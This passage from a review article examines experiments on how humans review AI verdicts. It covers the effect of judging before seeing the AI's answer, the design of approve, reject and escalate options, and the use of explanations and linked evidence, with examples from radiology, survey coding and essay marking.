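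When the advice was misleading, judging first nearly doubled the odds of a fully correct answer (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59) and cut the odds of fully copying the bad advice by about 60%. When the advice was good, the odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13, which is compatible with no loss of accuracy but also with a substantial one. Yan does not claim to have shown that the two orders are equivalent.

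Half of the advice in Yan's experiment was misleading, which is far more than most organisations would tolerate from a system in use. The judgement-first group saw the evidence first and committed to an answer, so the experiment also can't separate the effects of the two.

### Radiologists and physicians

Professionals might respond differently, since they have established ways of working and more reason to trust their own reading. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists employed by the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's estimates alongside the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading first and could revise it after seeing the AI's estimates.

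The final readings matched the AI on 91% of findings in the verdict-first group and 89% in the judgement-first group. Accuracy was 91% and 90% respectively, compared with 94% for the AI alone. These percentages are hard to interpret because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been 93% accurate.

The clearest sign of anchoring is how radiologists responded to a red triangle, which the display showed beside any finding to which the AI gave a confidence of at least 60%. Nothing in an X-ray changes abruptly at that threshold, so a sudden jump in diagnoses there must come largely from the triangle. Verdict-first radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Judgement-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%, a jump about half as large. The groups differed mostly on non-urgent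 findings. When the AI flagged a critical finding, the two groups reported it almost equally often (67% and 65%).

Lower agreement with the AI did not mean better accuracy. On the findings where radiologists were least likely to dispute the right answer, the groups compared as follows:

| | Verdict first | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

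Judging before seeing the AI's answer made the radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, this did not improve their overall performance. With 19 participants, differences this small could also be due to chance.

The judgement-first radiologists made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional readings, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They found its help useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the verdict-first group, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also seemed to doubt themselves less. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 9% of cases, compared with 22% in the verdict-first group. This resembles the judge-advisor experiments, in which people stick too closely to their own first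 estimate.

Reviewers do sometimes change their first answers, though. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after assessing written cases themselves. Physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system, which compared them with its own and criticised both. Afterwards, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Software that explains each disagreement may therefore persuade people to reconsider where a red triangle does not.

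Even so, physicians did not score higher when they went first. They averaged 82%, compared with 85% when the AI went first, and the difference was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

The trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice, because the AI was good at the task and scored higher alone than either group. Transcripts also suggested that the physicians' answers had influenced the AI, despite instructions to analyse each case independently. A designer who wants an independent second opinion should generate it before the AI receives the reviewer's answer.

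### An AI that stops working

Schlicker and colleagues expected that judging a case before seeing the AI's answer would help most when the AI breaks down. Their heart-sound experiment had 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 people with more experience. Half saw the AI's classification just before hearing the recording. The others listened first, classified the sound and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's classification and could listen again and change their answer.

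All participants heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and the AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. They didn't know this, and the researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the judgement-first group averaged 52% accuracy and the verdict-first group 65%. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the judgement-first group must have accepted 48% of the AI's wrong classifications and the verdict-first group 35%.

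The experiment gives good evidence against a large benefit from judging first in the last block, but only weak evidence that it does harm. The significant result (p = 0.037) came from a test of whether the difference between the groups changed across the four blocks. The 95% confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap in the last block, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −2 to 27.

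Participants in the judgement-first group gave their first answers unaided, and the accuracy of those answers did not change significantly across the blocks. Many must have recorded the right answer and then abandoned it. Yet their confidence in their first answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement instead of the system.

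Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in about 22% of cases, and the AI will be right in 86% of those disagreements. A physician who believes the 96% figure should therefore usually switch to the AI's answer when they disagree. A false belief about the AI's accuracy is enough to explain the participants' behaviour, without assuming blind deference to a machine.

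By the same calculation, an AI that is always wrong will disagree with this physician in 80% of cases, nearly four times as often as expected. But only three participants in each group mentioned declining reliability without prompting, and when the researchers asked directly about changes, a third of the judgement-first group reported a decline. Participants saw the disagreements one at a time. A running count beside the expected number might have alerted them, and a judgement-first design provides the data needed for that count.

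Other evidence confirms that confidence matters, though perhaps not enough to explain the whole result. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzed 206 disagreements between people and an AI and found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. In the heart-sound experiment, confidence fell by about a third of a point after the AI's advice. If the same relationship held there, that drop would raise a 50% chance of switching to only about 55%.

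The explanation also doesn't account for the difference between the groups, since both had heard the 96% figure and their trust in the AI did not differ significantly. The judgement-first group may have lost more confidence because the AI repeatedly contradicted answers they had just recorded, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Telling some physicians that the AI was 96% accurate and others that its accuracy was unknown would test the figure's effect more directly.

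The blocks always came in the same order, so the decline in the AI's accuracy coincided with any fatigue or practice effects. The last block combined an AI that was always wrong with mismatched visual traces, so the design can't separate their effects. Participants also worked without a patient or any other clinical information, and few real systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

### Withholding the verdict

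Some researchers would prefer not to show a verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) compares two friends who help with difficult decisions. One gives an answer and argues for it, while the other asks what options you are considering and offers evidence for and against each. Miller thinks most AI tools resemble the first friend, and that cognitive forcing only delays the answer.

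Miller proposes hypothesis-driven support, which he also calls evaluative AI. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions highlights the three most plausible of seven possible diagnoses. The doctor selects one and sees which features of the lesion count for and against it, then does the same for the others. Miller expects this to stop people from fixating on a single answer. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

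Miller recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore the options. He acknowledges that people who ignore an AI's explanations may also ignore its evidence, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 people who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The software calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price:

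weight of evidence = log [P(feature | this price) / P(feature | other prices)]

For example, if 60% of low-priced houses are old but only 20% of other houses are, learning that a house is old triples the odds that its price is low. The weight is then the logarithm of 3. A negative weight would count against a low price.

One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The AI was wrong about half of the houses.

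| What people saw | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Differed from the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

Hiding the prediction reduced false agreement in both cases, but people made poor use of the evidence when they couldn't tell which price it supported. Showing the evidence for every price avoided much of this problem and took no longer (about 18 minutes in all three groups).

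This evidence still came from the AI, so hiding the verdict did not make it independent, and it could mislead people on its own. For one house, it pointed strongly to a medium price when the true price was high, and Le and colleagues report that everyone who saw it chose medium.

Material that people can check for themselves may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes tests of a fact-checking assistant on cases where the AI was unsure. Showing people the evidence it had gathered and search results, without its judgement, raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's judgement was right. When the AI's judgement was wrong, their accuracy did not change significantly. No other form of assistance tested improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

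A design can also change how people decide without detectably changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had recommendations from an AI that was 70% accurate, some had hypothesis-driven support, and some had no AI. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to decide that a theme was present.

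Here the criterion c measures reluctance to accept a theme, not reluctance to reject an AI assessment. It averaged about 1.16 without an AI, which means people were very reluctant. Plain recommendations lowered it by 0.19 and recommendations with explanations by 0.34. Hypothesis-driven support lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant.

The recommendations moved people closer to the neutral point, a c of zero, although Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. Whether it is an improvement depends on how harmful each of the two errors is. In a forensic investigation, where a false match could implicate an innocent person, a cautious threshold may be preferable. The difference between plain recommendations and hypothesis-driven support is only 0.10 and, given the published standard errors of 0.06, could be due to chance.

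They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion. However, the participants were members of the public, so this result is weak evidence about professional reviewers.

### When the order is worth its cost

Changing the order usually means accepting fewer of the AI's errors and making less use of its correct answers. Let G be the gain in accuracy when the AI is wrong and L the loss when it is right. If all errors are equally bad, the change pays once the AI's error rate exceeds

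L / (G + L)

Applying this formula to three of the experiments gives rough thresholds:

| Experiment | Change from verdict first | G (points) | L (points) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Cognitive forcing | 19 | 5 | 21% |
| Le and colleagues | Evidence for and against every option | 21 | 7 | 24% |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Recorded judgement | 4 | 2 | 33% |

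The figures for Le and colleagues measure agreement with the AI rather than correct answers. Someone who avoids the AI's wrong price may still choose another wrong one, so the true threshold for that study is probably higher. All three estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that changing the order improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong quite often.

The break-even rates fall sharply when false acceptance is the worse error. If it is five times as bad as a wrongful rejection, G counts five times as much, and the rates drop to between about 5% and 9%. A proctoring company that worries most about accusing honest candidates could therefore justify having reviewers judge first with a much more accurate AI than a company that only wants the highest accuracy could.

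Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer helps reviewers only if they have enough reason to keep that judgement when the AI disagrees. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, it didn't help people who believed the AI was 96% accurate, even though the AI was always wrong.

Sometimes the workflow makes it impractical for reviewers to judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict. A proctor who normally receives only flagged sessions knows the verdict on each one already. To hide it, the company would have to mix in unflagged sessions, and an equal mix would double the number of recordings to watch.

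The effect on review time depends on how long people already spend on each case. Fogliato's radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both groups. In the trial with American physicians, those who went first took 57 seconds longer on cases that lasted over ten minutes. This difference was not significant, though it grew to 92 seconds when Everett and colleagues excluded people who had departed from the procedure. The proportional increase was much larger for the quick decisions in Benk and Miller's study, where participants took 28.9 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds with hypothesis-driven support. Over 500 cases, that difference would add about 2.7 hours.

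Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the AI's uncertainty to help limit cognitive forcing to the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This saves time but does not protect reviewers from errors the AI makes confidently. Requiring reviewers to judge a random sample of the remaining cases before seeing the AI's verdict would catch some of those errors and show how often reviewers disagree with the AI when it hasn't influenced them.

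## Experiments on approving, rejecting and correcting

Whatever order the evidence and verdict come in, the reviewer finishes by clicking or typing something, and the designer decides how much. Suppose an AI grader has given an essay 80 marks. The screen could offer:

- one click to approve the mark, or a whole batch of marks
- approve and reject buttons that take equal effort
- approval with one click, but rejection only with a written reason, as in the UK Home Office's IPIC tool for immigration cases
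- approval with one click, but rejection only with a corrected mark
- an empty field in which the reviewer chooses a mark afresh
- a written reason for either choice
- escalation, which sends the essay to a second marker
- a pre-selected default, under which the 80 stands unless the reviewer objects.

The reviewer's choice also has to control what happens next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a gate, which blocks a rejected action, from an advisory review, which can record the rejection without blocking the action.

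### Having to supply the right answer

Beck and colleagues tested whether extra effort discourages rejection by having 2,784 paid online workers in the United States check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table from a report and a figure for one year and one emissions category, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

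Everyone checked the same ten tables. The experiment varied three things in a 2×2×2 design, with eight groups. Half of the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the rest only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. Half of the participants also learned that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 fee. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

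People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Overall, they were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%, p = 0.028).

The difference in accuracy disappeared in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent. But the regression isn't obviously better than the plain comparison, which was already fair because people were randomly assigned to the groups. Having to type a figure may also change how long people take, and if it does, adjusting for time removes part of the effect. Either way, the two-point difference is small, about one extra correct decision for every seven people.

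The abstract makes the results sound more alarming than they are. It says that requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but omits that wrongful rejections fell and accuracy held up. Engagement was measured by the number of corrections, so a person who rightly leaves a correct figure alone counts as less engaged than one who wrongly changes it.

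People caught fewer errors but also wrongly rejected fewer right answers, which is the pattern a shift in criterion produces. Going by the rounded averages, the rate of wrongful rejection must have fallen by roughly five points or more for accuracy to rise by two. Sensitivity may also have improved slightly, because people had to find a better figure in the table before rejecting the AI's, and some who looked may have discovered that the AI's figure was right.

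Where losing the corrections is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct those marked wrong. This should recover the missed errors but also bring back the wrongful rejections. If an AI is wrong in one case out of twenty, and reviewers respond as they did in the experiment, most of the extra rejections will be of correct answers. The split makes sense if missed errors are much more harmful than wrongful rejections, or if the second group reliably notices when a figure needs no correction.

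### Which errors people caught, and who caught them

Detection depended far more on the kind of error than on the correction requirement. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, such as one for the wrong year. They caught only 31% of figures that broke a rule for what counted as valid, although a summary of the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. In another table the AI's figure was right, but recognising this required knowing the two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

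At most seven of the tables contained an error, so each of these rates depends on very few cases. Still, laziness doesn't easily explain the gap between 77% and 31%, because people spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds) as on right ones (55 seconds). Many of them apparently looked at the evidence and didn't understand what it meant, a problem that changing the buttons can't fix.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors had a consistent effect. Under the cost-of-checking model, both should have mattered, since a bonus gives reviewers more to gain from checking and a run of errors should lower their estimate of the AI's accuracy. But the bonus was worth only about 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning it. Participants also weren't told which errors they had missed, so the less careful ones may have learned nothing from the early errors.

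A week before the experiment, some participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more sceptical half were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and suggest measuring them when choosing reviewers.

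The result does not fully support that advice. Four of the seven counted figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%, against 43% for one who approved everything. An inclination to reject was therefore an advantage here, but it could be a handicap with an AI that is right 95% of the time. The attitudes were also not randomly assigned, and more than half of the participants (1,554) had no attitude score because they had not taken the survey.

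### Checking another person's work in surveys

Survey organisations had this problem long before they used AI. For example, when people describe their jobs in their own words, a coder assigns each answer to a category and a second person checks the code. In dependent verification, the checker sees the first code, much as a reviewer sees an AI's verdict. In independent verification, the checker codes the answer again without seeing the first code.

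*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with two kinds of dependent check. People checking a list of homes added only 81% of the missing homes, and people checking codes missed at least half of the errors. This difference may resemble the one in the emissions experiment, since a missing home is visible from the street, while recognising a wrong occupation code takes judgement.

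According to Lyberg and colleagues, independent verification reduces missed errors but costs more, is harder to administer and produces errors of its own. In AI review, the equivalent is for the reviewer to choose a label without seeing the AI's. When the two labels differ, someone has to decide which is right. If the organisation always prefers the reviewer's label, the reviewer's mistakes will replace correct AI labels.

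People also accept false statements about their own lives. Surveys that interview the same households every year often remind them of their last answer and ask whether it still applies. In one American survey, 610 people received a reminder of their answer from two interviews earlier, which contradicted their answer from the most recent one. Only a third corrected it. Eggs and Jäckle (2015) point out in *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding* that the true answer was unknown, so some of those who accepted the reminder may have been right to do so.

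Eggs and Jäckle studied a similar fault in a German survey. A processing error led interviewers to tell 393 households that they had been receiving a welfare benefit at the last interview, when they had reported that it had ended. The researchers could check the truth for 354 of these households in official benefit records. A large proportion did not correct the false statement.

The wording made this easy. The interviewer asked only when the benefit had ended, not whether the statement was true. To reject the statement, people had to interrupt with an unprompted objection. This is similar to a review screen where approval is pre-selected.

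However, signs of low effort elsewhere in the interview didn't predict who accepted the statement. People with a more complicated benefit history were more likely to accept it, which suggests that many were unsure of the dates. A design that keeps a claim unless the reviewer objects is therefore riskiest in hard cases, where even a conscientious reviewer may be too unsure to do so.

### Recommendations as defaults

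An AI's recommendation can act as a default even when nothing on the screen is pre-selected, because reviewers can feel they have something to lose by overruling it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models this effect. The best evidence comes from Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, which studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright separates this effect from that of the algorithm's predictions, and considers the results consistent with recommendations changing what judges stand to lose from a decision.

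The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* notes that a judge's mistake becomes visible only when a released defendant fails to appear for trial. Nobody finds out whether a detained defendant would have appeared. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation can put some of the blame on the algorithm if things go wrong, which would make release less risky for the judge.

The 30–40% figure measures how much the recommendations influenced judges' decisions, but doesn't show whether those decisions got better. If judges had been detaining too many people out of fear of blame, the recommendations may have corrected that bias. When an algorithm recommends the option that already carries less risk of blame, a reviewer has little reason to disagree.

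### A reason for either choice

If reviewers must write a reason whether they approve or reject an assessment, both choices take about the same effort, and writing the reason might make them think. Some Australian university teachers already ask students to justify each use of AI output in 50 to 75 words.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, compared two ways of reviewing AI suggestions in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and GPT-4.1 returned eight suggestions. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure unsuited to a proposal. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, while another 64 also had to give a brief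 reason for each decision.

| | Click only | Click and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last two rows apply the formulas for d′ and c to the average rates, counting the rejection of a flawed suggestion as a hit. The values are approximate because averaging hides differences between students, but the contrast with the emissions experiment is clear. Extra work on both choices made students better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and acceptance fell for each of the four flaws, whereas extra work on rejections alone in the emissions experiment made people more reluctant to reject.

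The reasoning itself may not have caused the effect. Students who had to write reasons also spent longer on the suggestions, and being asked for reasons could have made them suspect an error. Tao and colleagues reply that suspicion alone would have lowered acceptance of the sound suggestions too. That is a fair argument against suspicion as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out the extra time. They propose a control group that writes something of similar length without evaluating the suggestion.

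The extra time is also a drawback. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about 120 seconds to 297, or from 15 seconds per suggestion to 37.

A third group saw a screen like those of commercial writing assistants, with options to accept all the suggestions, reject all of them or accept some. In this group 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who had to click on each suggestion and 16% of those who had to give reasons. Tao and colleagues conclude that requiring more clicks doesn't make people think more. But the accept-all and click-each groups had only 62 and 65 students, so the data are compatible with a difference of about 15 points in either direction. A software fault also prevented students who chose "some" from picking more than one suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether bulk approval changes how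 people judge individual items.

### Boilerplate and blanket rejection

People may write anything to get past the box, as many of Tao's students did. The most common reasons for accepting a flawed suggestion were vague endorsements such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Other students repeated the AI's claim that a change would improve the flow. Some rejected all the flawed suggestions with the same reason, "Not really necessary".

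Students who correctly rejected the invented theory often did so for poor reasons. Only 14 of them said that anything was factually wrong with it, while 24 objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. For 18 of those 24, that was the only objection. These students might well have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

Requiring written reasons helped on average despite a good deal of boilerplate, but the students had to give them for only eight decisions. A proctor who writes reasons all day has far more opportunity to settle on a stock phrase. Organisations that keep written reasons as proof of careful review should be especially wary, because a reviewer can write a plausible sentence for a decision made on the wrong grounds. Written reasons are more useful for identifying careless reviewing. Tao's students who accepted everything typically wrote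 short, superficial reasons and took less than half as long as the others.

Extra scrutiny could also make people reject good assessments to be safe. The students showed no sign of this, although the confidence interval for sound suggestions allows for a modest fall in acceptance. It can happen, however, when people expect someone to review their use of AI. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the researchers told some participants that a member of the team would do this. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, these participants switched to its answer 6.9 percentage points less often than the control group, which switched 79% of the time. They were also right less often, even though their pay depended only on being right.

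That warning was about being watched, and it singled out use of the AI. A rule that requires a reason only for approvals might have the same effect, because it also implies that agreeing with the AI is the suspicious choice.

Being willing to overrule an algorithm also does not guarantee better results outside the laboratory. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment at a car parts retailer in which merchants could override an algorithm's demand forecasts. On average, their overrides made results worse.

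### What happens after a rejection

A reviewer who only presses "reject" leaves someone else to find the right answer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) tested this arrangement with language models instead of human reviewers. One model answered questions, a reviewer accepted or rejected the answers, and the first model revised the rejected ones. When the model reviewed its own work, it caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of its correct answers, and accuracy didn't significantly improve. A reviewer from a different family of models caught fewer errors but improved accuracy. It needed 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

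Self-review would have done even worse if the first model had changed its answers more often when the reviewer rejected them. In the 18 cases where the reviewer rejected a correct answer, the model kept its answer 15 times and changed to a wrong one three times. Human colleagues may defer to a reviewer more readily, which would make wrongful rejections more damaging.

Asking reviewers to make the correction themselves, instead of handing it over, brings back the extra effort that Beck and colleagues studied. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) notes that a person who has spotted a possible flaw must still find the correction and make the edit. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to offer specific alternatives where they can, because choosing one takes less effort than typing a correction. The emissions task could have let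 reviewers click on the right cell instead of typing its contents. If every cell were available, reviewers could choose any of them, whereas a short list of the AI's next-best guesses could steer them towards another wrong answer.

Editing in place suits text better than yes-or-no verdicts. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), teaching assistants could accept, edit or dismiss an AI's comments on students' work. They rarely asked it for a new comment, because the first was usually "good enough" and they preferred to make small changes. One added a hint about the economics to a comment that was otherwise fine. This shows what reviewers find convenient, but not how many errors they miss. A reviewer who is editing a comment's wording may not consider whether the comment should be there.

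Escalation lets a reviewer pass doubtful cases to a second marker. Suppose that a reviewer loses 10 points for approving a wrong mark or rejecting a right one, and 3 points for escalating, and that the second marker is always right. The reviewer does best to escalate when they think the chance that the mark is wrong is between 30% and 70%. If the penalty for escalating is 5 points or more, escalating is never better than deciding, so reviewers have no reason to use the button. If the penalty is close to zero, reviewers can escalate nearly every case, which leaves most of the work to the second marker.

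### Comparing the options

This table lists the errors that each option seems likely to make more common, compared with plain approve and reject buttons. Only two of the options have been tested directly against such buttons in studies that counted both kinds of error.

| Response option | Error it is likely to raise | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| One-click approval of a batch | False acceptance | Partly: Tao and colleagues found no clear difference in how many people accepted everything |
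| Written reason to reject only | False acceptance | No; inferred from the effort involved and from Beck and colleagues |
| Corrected value to reject | False acceptance, with fewer wrongful rejections | Yes, by Beck and colleagues |
| Label chosen afresh | Wrongful rejection, if the reviewer's label always wins | Indirectly, in survey verification |
| Written reason for either choice | Neither, in the one test | Yes, by Tao and colleagues |
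| Editing in place | False acceptance of the substance | No |
| Escalation | Neither, if the second reviewer is better and has time | No |
| Pre-selected approval | False acceptance | Indirectly, by Eggs and Jäckle and by Albright |

The two direct tests are hard to compare because they used different tasks and people. In both, about half of the AI's output was wrong. A more useful experiment would give four groups the same cases, with mostly correct AI output, and ask for a written reason for rejections only, for approvals only, for both or for neither. If the effort of writing a reason drives the effect, asking for reasons only for rejections and asking only for approvals should move the criterion in opposite directions. If writing a reason makes people think, the group that writes one for every decision should have the highest sensitivity.

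## Experiments on what is shown beside the verdict

In the emissions experiment, many people missed errors even when they could see the evidence. Designers can add material beside the verdict to help reviewers catch errors, and each option lets them check something different. The table below illustrates the options with an essay that an AI grader gave 80 marks.

| Material | What the reviewer sees | What they can check with it |
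|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A paragraph of reasons for the 80 | Whether the reasons fit the mark, but not whether they fit the essay |
| Confidence score | "85% confident" | Nothing about this essay, though it may show which essays need the most time |
| Highlighted passages | The words that most influenced the mark | Whether those words mean what the AI took them to mean |
| Links to source evidence | A passage for each claim | Whether the passage exists and supports the claim |
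| Critique | A list of faults in the AI's marking | Whether each listed fault is real, but not whether the list is complete |
| Arguments on both sides | A case for a high mark and a case for a low one | Which case the essay supports, if the reviewer can test them |
| Withheld verdict | No mark on some essays | Nothing, so the reviewer has to mark those essays unaided |

### Explanations and wrong advice

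Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. In one of them, people working alone judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often, even an explanation they haven't read, will raise their score.

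Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, and about 100 people completed each version of each task. In two tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly. The third task used logic questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65%. Participants earned more for right answers, and in the review tasks they learned after each answer whether it was correct.

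Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words that supported the AI's answer, sometimes along with words that supported the opposite answer. For the logic questions, it was a written justification of up to two sentences.

On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working alone. Accuracy was 88% when highlights for the AI's answer were added. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence score in any task. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

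Book reviews were an exception, as the highlights improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves and learned to trust it less. Reviewers who get no feedback, or whose AI makes less obvious mistakes, may not learn to do so.

In one version, a researcher chose the most convincing passages by hand to serve as explanations. These did not significantly improve participants' accuracy either, although more participants found them useful than the AI's own explanations (53% against 38% on beer reviews).

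Participants' comments help explain why. The researchers coded comments from about 330 people who had seen explanations. Only 17 said they used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used them to read faster. Reading faster is risky when the AI has highlighted the wrong sentence. One book review opened with praise but ended with criticism, and a person who stopped at the highlighted opening would have agreed with the AI's mistaken verdict.

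The confidence score was hard to beat because the AI made most of its errors when it was less confident. In each review task, it was wrong about seven of the 25 reviews on which it was less confident and one of the other 25. Someone who read only the lower-confidence reviews carefully would have covered seven of the eight errors. But the researchers had adjusted the scores beforehand to match the AI's actual accuracy. A score that doesn't track errors would direct reviewers to the wrong cases, and even a good score doesn't help them find errors the AI makes with high confidence.

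### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, interpreted these results differently. In line with the checking-cost model, they argued that explanations had failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an explanation of an answer about a passage, a person has to read the passage, and by then they could have answered the question themselves.

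They tested this account by having participants look for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in harder mazes but made no difference in easy ones. Two more studies, with 340 and 286 people, varied how hard the explanation was to follow, and easier explanations produced larger reductions. In a fourth study, with 114 people, participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for accuracy. In the last study, with 76 people, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow or came with harder mazes.

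These results count against the idea that people defer to any explanation they see. But the task was unusually favourable, because anyone can follow a proposed route through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, while no similar test can prove that an essay deserves a score of 80.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with Bansal, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This is a stricter requirement than being easy to follow, because a reviewer can read a clear explanation in seconds and still have no way to tell whether the answer is right.

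Suppose the essay argues for school uniforms and deserves 60. The AI gave it 80 because it mistook one paragraph for a reply to an opposing argument. The marker's screen might show this rationale:

*80/100. The essay states a clear position, supports it with relevant examples and engages thoughtfully with opposing views. Occasional lapses in style keep it out of the top band.*

The reasons fit a mark of 80, but they would fit almost any good essay. To find the mistake, the marker has to read the whole essay and look for opposing views, which is most of the work of marking. The remark about style may also make the rationale seem more balanced than it is.

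Now suppose the screen breaks the same mark down by criterion and links each part to a passage:

| Criterion | AI's mark | Linked passage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear position | 18/20 | "Every school should require a uniform." |
| Relevant evidence | 24/30 | "Lateness at my school fell after uniforms came in." |
| Answers an opposing argument | 22/30 | "Some people say uniforms save parents money, and they are right." |
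| Style | 16/20 | "Its a question of fairness." |

The third passage agrees with the writer, so it is not an opposing argument. A marker who opens the link can see this by reading one sentence and glancing at the paragraph around it. If the essay answers no opposing argument elsewhere and the right mark for that criterion is 2, the total falls to 60.

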